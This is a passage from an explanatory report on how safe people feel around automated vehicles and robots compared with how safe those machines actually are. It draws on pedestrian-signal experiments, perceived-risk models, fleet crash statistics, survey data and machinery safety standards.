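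It would also need more people than the Sydney study. In the driving simulator, the attractive touchscreen raised felt security by 0.29 points, and the reported interval implies that the standard deviation of this difference across students was about 0.8. Detecting a similar effect with 80% probability would take a little over 60 people, while 25 people would give a probability of only about 40%.

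Researchers often add a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. In the example with three raters, the decoration raises attractiveness by 2 points, and within each design every extra point of attractiveness goes with one extra point of safety. The analysis would therefore credit attractiveness with an increase of 2 × 1 = 2 points. But safety falls by 2 points overall, so the analysis would attribute a fall of 4 points to everything else about the decoration:

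−2 = 2 − 4.

This might be true, since the decoration could reassure people by being pretty and alarm them even more by hiding the signal. But if rater C is just more cheerful than rater A, attractiveness contributed nothing and the decoration's other features lowered perceived safety by only 2 points. The ratings are the same in both cases. Randomly assigning the lights shows how the decoration affects attractiveness and perceived safety, but the effect of attractiveness on perceived safety is still inferred from a correlation across people.

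Researchers can test an intermediate step better by changing it directly. For example, they could show everyone the same light but tell half of them that it had won a design prize. If this raised attractiveness ratings without making people feel safer, then finding the light attractive probably doesn't make people feel safe.

If different people rate each quality, one person's mood can't affect both ratings. Podsakoff and colleagues describe workplace studies that split each team at random, with one half rating one quality and the other half rating another. Vehicle researchers could split their raters the same way, collect ratings of 30 or more light designs, and correlate the designs' average scores. A correlation would then have to come from the designs, though attractive lights might seem safer because they are also clearer.

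Researchers can also preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. A plan for the pod might name the comparison between attractive and plain lights as the main test, state how many people will take part, and label all correlations as exploratory. Readers could then see whether the researchers had predicted a link between stimulation and perceived safety or had noticed it among 24 results.

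## Experiments that compare feeling safe with being in danger

The Sydney pod always stopped, so people's ratings could not be tested against actual danger. To test whether perceived safety follows actual safety, researchers have to vary the hazard as well as the design. They usually do this in simulators or with videos, and count an encounter as dangerous if the same movements would endanger someone on a real road. People in these experiments respond sensibly to gaps, speed and braking, but a false or misplaced signal can make them feel safer, or act less cautiously, in front of a vehicle that is not going to stop.

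### Merging traffic

In the merging-traffic simulator, participants supervised a partly automated car on a two-lane highway. In each of 18 events, another vehicle moved into their lane and braked. The distance or braking force varied between events. Participants rated the risk they had felt from 0 to 10. This perceived risk is roughly the opposite of perceived safety. Figalova and colleagues report that motion relative to neighbouring vehicles accounted for most of the variation in the ratings.

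He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, give the equation that an earlier paper fitted to these ratings:

R = 9.384 − 2.473 ln(g) − 0.201b − 0.038y + 0.470f,

where g is the smallest gap to the merging vehicle in metres and b is that vehicle's strongest braking in metres per second squared, written as a negative number. The rater's years with a driving licence are y, and f is 1 for women and 0 for men.

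For a man who has had a licence for ten years, the equation predicts a rating of 2.0 if the gap never falls below 20 metres and the other vehicle brakes gently (−2), and 6.6 if the gap shrinks to 5 metres and the vehicle brakes hard (−8). Halving the gap adds 1.7 points whatever the starting distance, and the hardest braking adds 1.2 points compared with the gentlest. Personal differences matter less. Women's ratings were about half a point higher than men's, and ten years of driving lowered ratings by about 0.4.

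Perceived risk therefore rose with factors that make a crash more likely. The experiment somewhat favoured this result, because the events differed only in how the vehicles moved. In a second experiment with the same traffic, the researchers tested five interfaces inside the car. Figalova and colleagues conclude that spoken announcements of the car's manoeuvres helped drivers feel safer, although the traffic was no less hazardous. The announcements could also have improved actual safety, because a driver who knows what the car is about to do may be more prepared to intervene.

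### A model of perceived risk

The equation works only for a vehicle directly ahead. To cover vehicles in any position, He and colleagues based a model on Fuller's risk allostasis theory, in which a driver's feeling of risk reflects how difficult the driving task is. They treat perceived risk as the difficulty of avoiding a collision and calculate it in four steps.

1. The model checks for a collision course. Another vehicle is on one if it gets closer while staying in the same direction from the driver, so that it looms larger without moving across the view.
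2. It finds the smallest change in the car's velocity that would avoid the collision. Suppose a car doing 60 km/h is 50 metres behind one doing 30 km/h. The driver could slow to 30 km/h, but a slight swerve would also be enough. The collision is six seconds away, so if both cars are 1.8 metres wide, the driver needs to move sideways at only 0.3 metres per second. With 10 metres left, the figure is 1.5 metres per second, so the difficulty is five times as high.
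3. It adjusts both vehicles' velocities for what the driver might expect. It adds a little for any current acceleration, and an imagined movement of the vehicles towards each other, in case the one in front suddenly brakes or the driver's own car drifts. Because of this step, the model predicts some perceived risk even behind a car travelling at the same speed.
4. It multiplies the result by a weight that increases with the car's own speed, because faster crashes do more harm.

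The model accounted for about 90% of the variation in the average ratings of the 18 events. Without the allowance for uncertain movements, it accounted for only 58%. It also accounted for 90% of the variation in another dataset, in which drivers rated obstacles that suddenly appeared in front of them.

Its predictions for individual ratings were much less accurate, with a typical error of about 2.3 points out of 10 in both datasets. Averaging hides how much people disagree about the same event. He and colleagues also fitted the model separately to each dataset and tested it on the same data, so it would probably do worse on new events.

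One of the rival models comes closer to testing whether perceived risk follows actual risk. Engineers designed the original to estimate actual collision risk from the probability of a crash and its energy. The version adapted by He and colleagues, who fitted the amount of uncertainty that drivers seem to allow for, accounted for 90% of the variation between average ratings in the merging events, but only 50% with the obstacles. Average perceived risk therefore matched an engineering estimate quite closely in merging, but much less closely with obstacles.

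### How perceived risk rises and falls

*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 2,164 people, who watched videos of 105 motorway events. The researchers cut each event into short clips and asked viewers to rate the most dangerous moment in each, which produced 141,628 usable ratings.

They then used the ratings to estimate how perceived risk changed from moment to moment. They assumed that each manoeuvre, such as a lane change, sets off a response that rises quickly and fades more slowly, and calculated how large each response had to be to reproduce the ratings. The shape of the response came from simulator drivers who had rated their perceived risk continuously. On nine simulator events the researchers had kept aside, the reconstructed curves differed from the continuous ratings by about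 0.29 points out of 10, with an average rank correlation of 0.72.

In these curves, two clips could have the same peak but very different average levels of perceived risk. The researchers also trained a neural network to predict the curves from the vehicles' movements. The network relied more on signs of conflict between vehicles while perceived risk was rising, and more on signs of stability while it was falling. The analysis describes only the network, though people may judge risk the same way.

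The timing of the curves is less certain than their height. In the 2023 paper, He and colleagues noticed that drivers in the merging experiment had pressed the pressure sensor in a fixed pattern, regardless of how risky each moment was, so they did not use those ratings to test their model's timing. If the drivers who supplied the response shape for the video study did the same, the slow fading of perceived risk could partly come from how they habitually pressed the sensor.

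### Speed, distance and size

People also tend to feel less safe around machines that move faster or come closer, as the studies of the industrial arm and the factory truck found. These reactions make sense, since a faster robot hits harder and a closer one leaves less time to react. A robot's kinetic energy increases with the square of its speed, so the walking robot had 16 times as much energy at 2 metres per second as at 0.5, but participants' danger ratings rose by only 0.28 on a six-point scale. They knew that the robot could not reach them, so a small increase may have been reasonable. However, a six-point scale could hardly express a sixteenfold difference. Such ratings are better suited to ranking hazards than to measuring how much more dangerous one is than another.

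The wording of a question can also affect the results. In *Toward a Holistic Communication Approach to an Automated Vehicle's Communication With Pedestrians*, Lau, Jipp and Oehl (2022) showed 149 people videos of a small automated car and an automated bus. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the bus as more dangerous (3.81 against 2.79) and more threatening (3.99 against 2.77), but they rated the two vehicles as almost equally safe (4.28 and 4.30). Larger vehicles put pedestrians at greater risk of serious injury, and the danger ratings reflected this difference while the safety ratings did not.

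People can also misjudge danger in ways that protect them. Lau and colleagues cite experiments in which people expected a large vehicle to reach them sooner than a small one, even though both would arrive at the same time. Pedestrians therefore wait for longer gaps before crossing in front of large vehicles.

### A false signal to cross

Lau and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens when a vehicle's light contradicts its movement. Each participant watched 12 videos from the viewpoint of a pedestrian in a street without marked priority. The vehicle had no light, a steady light band that showed it was driving itself, or a pulsing band that meant it would give way. A tutorial explained the lights beforehand. In half the videos the vehicle slowed almost to a halt, and in the other half it kept going at 30 km/h. Every video ended with the vehicle 11 metres away, a distance it would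 cover in about 1.3 seconds at 30 km/h.

The pulsing light was therefore false in two of the videos, one with each vehicle. The table gives average ratings from 1 to 7.

| | No light | Steady light | Pulsing light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived safety, car not slowing | 2.37 | 3.17 | 3.58 |
| Perceived safety, bus not slowing | 2.37 | 2.97 | 3.73 |
| Willingness to cross, car not slowing | 1.89 | 2.22 | 3.55 |
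| Willingness to cross, bus not slowing | 1.66 | 1.89 | 3.54 |
| Willingness to cross, car slowing | 3.96 | 4.17 | 5.75 |
| Willingness to cross, bus slowing | 3.78 | 4.17 | 5.67 |

The false light raised perceived safety by more than a point compared with no light, although the vehicle approached at the same speed. People were almost as willing to cross in front of a car with a false light (3.55) as one that was slowing without a light (3.96). The average ratings for vehicles that kept going were all below the middle of the scale, so most people were still wary.

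The steady light also seems to have raised perceived safety, even though it did not show whether the vehicle would stop. For the small car, the further difference between the steady and pulsing lights was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Lau and colleagues measured perceived safety with a single question about whether participants found the vehicle's behaviour "safety-enhancing". Some people may have rated the vehicle higher just because it had a light, without feeling much safer.

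Watching on a screen may exaggerate the influence of lights, because a bright band is easy to see on a monitor but a change in speed is harder to judge. Lau and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Dey and colleagues that used a more realistic vehicle. When the vehicle's light contradicted its movement, pedestrians relied mainly on the movement.

Other experiments let people act on a false signal. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues (2020) had 60 people each make 50 crossing decisions in a simulator that projects a street around the pedestrian. When the car gave way, its interface normally came on about a second before or after it began to brake, depending on the participant's group. In two trials, the interface came on but the car did not brake. According to Lau and colleagues, pedestrians still crossed. In *Overtrust in External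 Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) showed one group of participants faulty displays in virtual reality. Lau and colleagues count this among the studies that found overtrust, but it had only 18 participants.

*The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust* (2022) defines overtrust as trust that exceeds what a system can do. A pedestrian who overtrusts an external interface may pay too little attention to the vehicle's movement. The opposite error is distrust, where people ignore a signal that would have helped them.

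### A "Walk" sign in the wrong lane

A true signal can still mislead someone. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) had 45 people aged 20 to 28 cross a virtual four-lane street. Automated vehicles approached in the two lanes nearest to the pedestrian, at 14.4 km/h and four seconds apart. In each of the 18 trials, the vehicles in only one of these lanes gave way. Vehicles in each lane had no sign, a sign advising the pedestrian ("Walk" or "Stop"), or a sign describing what the vehicle was doing ("Braking" or "Driving").

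The danger is that a pedestrian sees "Walk" on a vehicle in the second lane and steps out in front of one in the first. When vehicles in the first lane had no sign, "Walk" in the second lane misled 24 of the 45 participants (53%), and "Braking" misled five (11%). With a "Driving" sign on the nearer vehicles, the proportion misled by "Walk" fell to 9%, but with a "Stop" sign it was still 47%. Perhaps people who saw "Walk" and "Stop" at once had trouble telling which vehicle each instruction was about.

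Ye and colleagues counted participants as "misled" if they looked at the nearer vehicles and waited for less time than people usually did when vehicles in the other lane had no sign. This did not require a collision, and it could include a quick pedestrian who judged the gap correctly. But misled participants had about five times the odds of a serious conflict in the first lane, so the measure does seem to identify riskier crossings.

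A serious conflict here means that the vehicle reached the crossing point less than 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian left it. In the first lane, this gap averaged 2.63 seconds without signs in either lane and between 1.21 and 2.01 seconds with signs in one or both lanes.

Participants nevertheless rated the advice signs as more useful and satisfying than the signs describing the vehicle. A design team relying on these ratings would have chosen the signs that misled far more people in the most dangerous combination. People who trusted automated vehicles or their interfaces more also had more serious conflicts in the first lane. Participants' conflicts were almost unrelated to how risky they considered automated vehicles in general.

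Ye and colleagues collected these opinions at the end of the session and did not ask how safe people had felt during each crossing. The study therefore shows that liking and trust can occur alongside smaller margins, but not whether the misled pedestrians felt safe as they stepped out.

### Risk compensation

In Fuller's theory, drivers also act to keep their feeling of risk within their preferred range. If pedestrians do the same, someone reassured by an interface may step out sooner and accept a smaller margin, until the crossing feels about as risky as it did before. This behavior, called risk compensation, is a particular problem for questionnaires because perceived safety could stay the same while actual safety fell.

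The Leeds simulator study fits this pattern, since the light band on a bus affected how soon people stepped out but not how safe they said they had felt. But people may have realized sooner from the band that the bus was stopping, in which case crossing earlier was no more dangerous. In a 2025 survey, about 80% of respondents felt safer with an external interface, and more said they would cross at once with one than without. That result is also ambiguous, since crossing at once is sensible if the vehicle is giving way.

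The smaller margins in Ye and colleagues' experiment have explanations other than risk compensation, although they look like better evidence for it. The averages appear to combine trials in which the nearer vehicles gave way with trials in which they did not. Waiting times are also evidence against risk compensation in some conditions. Signs in only one lane shortened the average wait from 11.7 seconds to between 7.6 and 9.5, as one would expect if pedestrians felt reassured. Signs in both lanes lengthened it to between 13.4 and 15.0 seconds, yet the margins were still smaller than without signs. These pedestrians, who waited longer and looked at more signs, were probably confused or distracted.

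The evidence that people follow false signals is stronger than the evidence for risk compensation, in which people offset the benefit of true signals by taking more risks. To test for risk compensation, researchers could give people a reliable interface for many crossings and then measure the safety margins they leave in front of vehicles that give no sign that they will stop. If those margins were smaller than the margins left by people who had never had an interface, reassurance would have made pedestrians less careful in general.

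### Telling safe encounters from dangerous ones

Higher perceived safety is good only if it is justified. Calibration is how closely perceived safety matches actual safety from one situation to the next. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) make a similar point about trust in automated driving, suggesting that designers could use calibrated trust as a benchmark.

Suppose that researchers test two designs in 50 safe and 50 dangerous encounters each, and ask after every encounter whether it felt safe.

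| | Design A | Design B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe encounters that felt safe | 45 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Dangerous encounters that felt safe | 10 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| All encounters that felt safe | 55% | 78% |

Design B wins easily on average perceived safety. But most of its advantage comes from dangerous encounters, where people ought to feel unsafe. A measure called d′ (pronounced "d prime") shows how well people told the two kinds of encounter apart:

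d′ = z(H) − z(F).

H is the share of safe encounters that felt safe, and F is the share of dangerous ones that felt safe. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. A d′ of zero means people felt safe equally often in both kinds of encounter. For design A, d′ is 1.28 − (−0.84), or about 2.1. For design B, it is 1.75 − 0.25, or 1.5.

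Design B makes people more inclined to feel safe in any encounter, and it also makes danger harder to recognise. If it had only the first effect, d′ would have stayed at 2.1 and about 18 of the dangerous encounters would have felt safe. With design B, 30 felt safe, and the additional 12 or so are due to poorer recognition of danger.

A study with no dangerous encounters, like the one in Sydney, would compare only the 45 with the 48 and find design B slightly better. Ratings from real streets would have nearly the same problem. If one encounter in a thousand is dangerous, 100,000 encounters include 100 dangerous ones. People would feel safe in about 90% of all encounters with design A and 96% with design B. Those averages come almost entirely from the safe encounters, so they would not show that people felt safe in 60 of the 100 dangerous encounters with design B, compared with 20 with design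 A.

Even a study that stages danger needs to be fairly large. With 50 encounters of each kind, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in d′ is about −0.3 to 1.6, which includes zero. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 235 safe and 235 dangerous encounters with each design, and more if the same people rated many of them.

### How a working signal compares with none

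Supporters of external interfaces can reply that a false signal is a malfunction, and that a working interface should be compared with no interface. Lau and colleagues' figures support them. Without a light, people's willingness to cross was 2.07 points higher when the small car slowed down than when it kept going. Dividing this by the typical spread of the ratings, about 1.7, gives 1.2, a rough equivalent of d′. With a working interface, whose light pulses when the car slows and stays steady when it doesn't, the difference is 3.53 points and the equivalent of d′ is 2.3. If the light pulsed whatever the car did, the equivalent of d′ would fall back to 1.2. The results for the bus are similar.

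A truthful light therefore seems to make it much easier for people to tell when to cross. With a light that always pulses, people can tell about as well as they can without a light, but they are more willing to step out whether or not the vehicle slows down. These figures measure willingness to cross because Lau and colleagues report perceived safety in less detail for vehicles that slowed down.

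Supporters can also argue that excessive caution has drawbacks. Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021), in *eHMI*, describe pedestrians on a Dutch campus who generally felt safe around automated shuttles but were distrustful about crossing in front of one at an unmarked place. In *How to improve pedestrians' trust in automated vehicles* (2023), people felt more secure and less uncertain about crossing when an automated vehicle had an interface than when it had none, which is a benefit if the vehicle stops as signalled.

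The value of this benefit depends on how often signals are wrong and whether people notice. Half of the pulsing lights in Lau and colleagues' videos were false, and participants still took them into account. False signals should be much rarer on real streets, so fewer people would encounter one. But those who did, after long experience of reliable signals, would have little reason to check it against the vehicle's movement.

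## How actual safety is established and what ratings add

Experiments with staged danger can show whether people recognise it, but not how often a vehicle on a real street will endanger them. To estimate that, engineers work out what could go wrong, test the machine, and count the harm it does over a known number of miles, none of which requires knowing how safe people feel.

### Hazards, tests and limits

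Engineers usually start with a hazard analysis. They list the ways a machine could hurt someone, estimate how likely and severe each is, and reduce the risks that are too high. For a driverless pod, the list might include a sensor failing to detect a child behind a parked car.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, sets acceptance criteria for such hazards and tests each new version of its software against them. It presents the results in a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Some of the evidence comes from simulations, including one study in which Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, with the software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the other driver. These simulations cover only crashes that human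 drivers had, and a driverless car may make mistakes that a person wouldn't.

Engineers can also limit how fast a robot moves and how hard it can press. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people, describes both approaches. If an arm moving at 1 metre per second takes 0.1 seconds to react to someone approaching and another 0.4 seconds to stop, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the specification assumes, covers 0.8 metres in that time. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it brakes and about 0.2 metres while braking. It therefore has to detect the person at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for sensor errors and outstretched hands.

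If the robot may touch people, the specification limits the force. A robot that traps someone may press with up to 140 newtons on the chest but only 65 on the face. The specification also limits pressure, based on tests in which 100 volunteers reported when pressure became painful. The pressure limits therefore depend partly on what people feel, although pain during contact is very different from unease about a robot across the room.

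The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, ISO's main standard for industrial robots, includes most of this material. It uses the term "collaborative applications" instead of "collaborative robots" because the same arm can be harmless with a soft gripper but dangerous with a blade.

### Miles without a death

Tests can't cover every situation, so researchers also need to compare a fleet's harm per mile with that of human drivers. In 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel for a convincing comparison. Its benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving.

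If a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, the chance that it completes m miles without a death is about e^(−rm). For 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.09 per 100 million miles, a fleet with exactly that rate should have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

m = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure from RAND. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two deaths would raise it to about 578 million.

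The benchmark also changes. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, gives a death rate of 1.10 for 2025, which requires about 272 million miles without a death. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives an estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which raises the requirement to about 303 million miles.

A fleet that is only slightly safer than human drivers will probably fail this test. With a death rate 20% below the benchmark, it would have a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death, compared with 74% if its rate were 90% below. Small improvements therefore take far more driving to demonstrate. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement. It criticises this and similar estimates for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there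 are few crashes, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's post to a mailing list, makes a different objection. Driverless cars are built with many precautions, so engineers already have some confidence in a car's safety before it has driven a mile, and the miles only need to add to that confidence. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the death rate is a tenth of the benchmark and a 10% chance that it equals the benchmark. About 76 million miles without a death would then raise the 90% to 95%. This reasoning is more realistic, but the shorter distance is justified only if the hazard analysis and tests justify the initial 90%.

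The Sydney pod study could not provide this kind of evidence, because its simulated pod always stopped and posed no actual danger. Even with a real pod, if none of the study's 100 encounters had ended in an injury, the same calculation would show only that fewer than about 3% of such encounters do.

### The crash record of a robotaxi service

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so researchers can compare injury rates sooner than death rates. At the 2013 rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet would need only about 4 million injury-free miles to show that its injury rate is lower.

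By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares Waymo's crash rates per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
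| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The figures imply that Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, leaving aside uncertainty in the human rate. Waymo's cars injured pedestrians in seven crashes, compared with an expected 93 or so. The reduction in rear-end crashes was smaller, from an expected 169 to 88.

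A robotaxi company counts every crash that any of its cars has, so its crash rate should be compared with the human rate per vehicle. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but the per-vehicle rate is one crash in 100 miles. Waymo's analysts use the per-vehicle rate and count crashes whoever was at fault. They also give more weight to human crash rates in the parts of each city where the robotaxis drive most. When they count injury crashes of any severity, they adjust for the roughly 32% that human drivers never report to the police. They make no such adjustment for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

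The comparison leaves out motorways and doesn't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could be safer than average without being as safe as a sober, attentive driver. Some of the cars were also empty, so they had nobody inside to be hurt. This can't explain most of the difference, though, because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and crashes with airbag deployment fell by as much.

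Waymo doesn't publish a separate death rate because its cars have driven just under 275 million miles, which is too few for a meaningful comparison. The US average is also a poor benchmark for deaths on city streets, since it includes fast rural roads. People have died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car hit an empty Waymo and other stopped vehicles in San Francisco, killing a man.

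Outside researchers have also found a large reduction in crashes. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Until a rule change in 2025, companies had to report even minor bumps, so the researchers read each report and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars. According to *Rise of the machines*, the study behind the announcement, highly automated vehicles were seldom the main cause of their crashes.

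The results differed between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo itself reports 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two analyses don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different years and types of crash and calculate the human rate differently. But the estimated benefit depends on these choices.

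Outsiders can't calculate crashes per mile for robotaxi companies other than Waymo. US regulators require the companies to report crashes but not mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo reports its mileage voluntarily.

### How safe people feel about robotaxis

Few people have ridden in a robotaxi. In February 2026, 5% of US adults had ridden in a driverless car, according to Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* (2026). Batur and Pendyala's *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, based on a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March, puts the share at about 7%. Surveys of the public therefore mostly record what people imagine a ride would be like.

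MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 Los Angeles County residents between February and May. Only 5% had recently used an autonomous ride-hailing service, and most doubted that such services were safe. Yet by the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles without seriously injuring anyone. Human drivers would have had about ten serious-injury crashes over the same distance.

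Wariness is common elsewhere too. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* found that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with them but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven cars.

Public opinion has been mixed as the vehicles have covered more miles. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) reports that US drivers became less comfortable with robotaxis over that period but more comfortable with automated trains. Malfunctions were the drivers' most frequent concern. In a 2025 survey by the motoring organisation AAA, reported by Kelley Blue Book, 13% of 888 adults would trust a self-driving car, up from 9% a year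 earlier, but 53% would not choose to ride in a robotaxi.

After the insurance institute's study, the head of an association of US highway safety officials warned against judging these vehicles by a "perception of a lack of safety that isn’t supported by data". The warning is fair for Waymo's rate of injuries on city streets. But survey respondents may have been thinking of other companies' cars, or of trips on motorways or in snow, for which there is much less data. A pedestrian also can't tell from an average over millions of miles whether the car in front of them has detected them. Comparing a survey with a crash record can show whether people are too worried overall, but not how well their feelings match the risk in each encounter.

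Riders will probably report feeling safer than other people, even if riding changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30% of the public feel safe about robotaxis in advance, and 15% of those people take a ride, compared with 1% of everyone else. About 5% of the public would have ridden, as in Pew's survey. Among the riders, 87% would feel safe, compared with 27% of the others. This 60-point gap would come entirely from who chose to ride. To measure the effect of riding itself, researchers could offer free rides to a random half of a group of volunteers and later survey both halves.

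### Predicting acceptance and use

Ratings of perceived safety are more useful for predicting whether people will accept and use a vehicle. In the 2021 survey of drivers of partly automated cars, Nordhoff and colleagues found no direct link between feeling safe and using the automation more often (−0.07, not statistically significant). But drivers who felt safer trusted the car more, and those who trusted it more used the automation more, with a strength of 0.21. Multiplying the two steps gives the indirect link:

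0.69 × 0.21 ≈ 0.14.

Perceived safety was modestly linked with use of the automation. Expecting the automation to make driving more comfortable and enjoyable had a stronger link (0.31). However, the researchers recruited drivers at Tesla charging stations, in owners' forums and among Toyota employees. Anyone too nervous to buy such a car was unlikely to take part, so the survey may underestimate how much perceived safety matters to the public.

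An earlier study reached almost the opposite conclusion about trust. In *Amused, accepted, and used?*, Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019) surveyed 125 people in Berlin as they got off an automated shuttle with a top speed of 12 km/h. Trust at first predicted whether they intended to use such vehicles (0.25). When the researchers added perceived safety to the model, perceived safety predicted intention (0.29), and the figure for trust fell to 0.10, which was no longer significant.

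The studies may disagree because the two ratings are so hard to separate. In Berlin, trust and perceived safety correlated at 0.71, with reliabilities of 0.77 and 0.69. Correcting for unreliability gives

0.71 / √(0.77 × 0.69) ≈ 0.97.

When two measures are nearly identical, small differences in wording or reliability can decide which one appears to matter. The outcomes also differed, since Nordhoff and colleagues asked how often people used automation they already had, while the Berlin passengers stated an intention.

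Later work hasn't settled the order of perceived safety and trust. *Instrument for the assessment of road user automated vehicle acceptance* (Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which perceived safety directly predicted the intention to use automated vehicles, and one on sharing the road with them in which trust had a direct effect and perceived safety only an indirect one. The order matters little for forecasting demand, but it matters more to a company deciding whether to spend money on making people feel safe or on earning their trust, if the two can be separated at all.

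General opinion and willingness to ride can also move in opposite directions. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of the company worsened during 2026, even as more of them said they would consider using it.

Acceptance can also affect actual safety. Someone who is afraid of a robotaxi and drives home tired instead may be taking the greater risk. Reassuring them would make them safer, provided the robotaxi is less likely to crash than they are.

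### Misread signals and stress

Ratings can reveal problems that crash records miss, such as a pedestrian misreading a signal and stepping back onto the kerb. Designers can find such a problem before the vehicle reaches a street, using ratings and comments from only 25 people, as with the glowing pod in Sydney.

Fear and stress are also harms in themselves. *Integrating Perceptions* points out that a robot built to cause only minor injuries, even in the worst collision, can still feel threatening to people nearby. Someone who works beside it all day may be under constant strain even if it never hits them.

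The paper's safety index shows one way for a robot to take such feelings into account. When a robot is approaching someone, the index is

((d − v²/2A − D_min) / (D_max − D_min))^ρ,

where d is the distance between them, v is the speed at which it is closing and A is the robot's strongest braking. D_min is the closest it may come and D_max is a distance at which it counts as fully safe. The researchers fit ρ to a person's ratings, and a higher value describes someone who wants more caution. Suppose that the robot is 2 metres away and approaching at 0.75 metres per second, and that it can brake at 1 metre per second squared. With the paper's example limits of 0.46 and 3.7 metres, the index is 0.39 when ρ is 1. It falls to 0.15 for a nervous person with a ρ of 2, and rises to 0.62 for a relaxed one with a ρ of 0.5.

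At about 0.74 metres the index reaches zero for everyone, because the robot has only just enough room to stop. A person's ratings can therefore change how cautious the robot is outside that distance but can't remove the limit. A designer could reasonably give nervous people more space. Letting a robot come faster or closer because someone feels relaxed would be riskier, since that person may not have noticed a hazard.

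Standards and law now treat stress as something that manufacturers should reduce. ISO/TS 15066 lists possible stress and fatigue as considerations when people work with robots, and ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, lists mental stress as a hazard. The EU's Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, which applies from 20 January 2027, goes further by legally requiring manufacturers to eliminate the discomfort, fatigue and "physical and psychological stress" that operators face, or reduce them to the minimum possible.

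The 2006 directive that the regulation replaces already required manufacturers to minimise psychological stress. The new text applies this duty specifically to people who share a space with a machine or interact with it. Where relevant, manufacturers must also design machines with self-evolving behaviour to communicate their planned actions to operators in an understandable way. This requirement fits the evidence that people feel less safe when they can't tell what a machine will do.

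The regulation sets no numerical limit for stress and prescribes no questionnaire. A manufacturer could use ratings as evidence that workers find a robot tolerable, but not to justify a robot that hits people too hard. The regulation also excludes ordinary road vehicles, which come under separate EU approval rules, so it would cover an automated truck that swerves round workers in a factory but not a driverless car that frightens a pedestrian.
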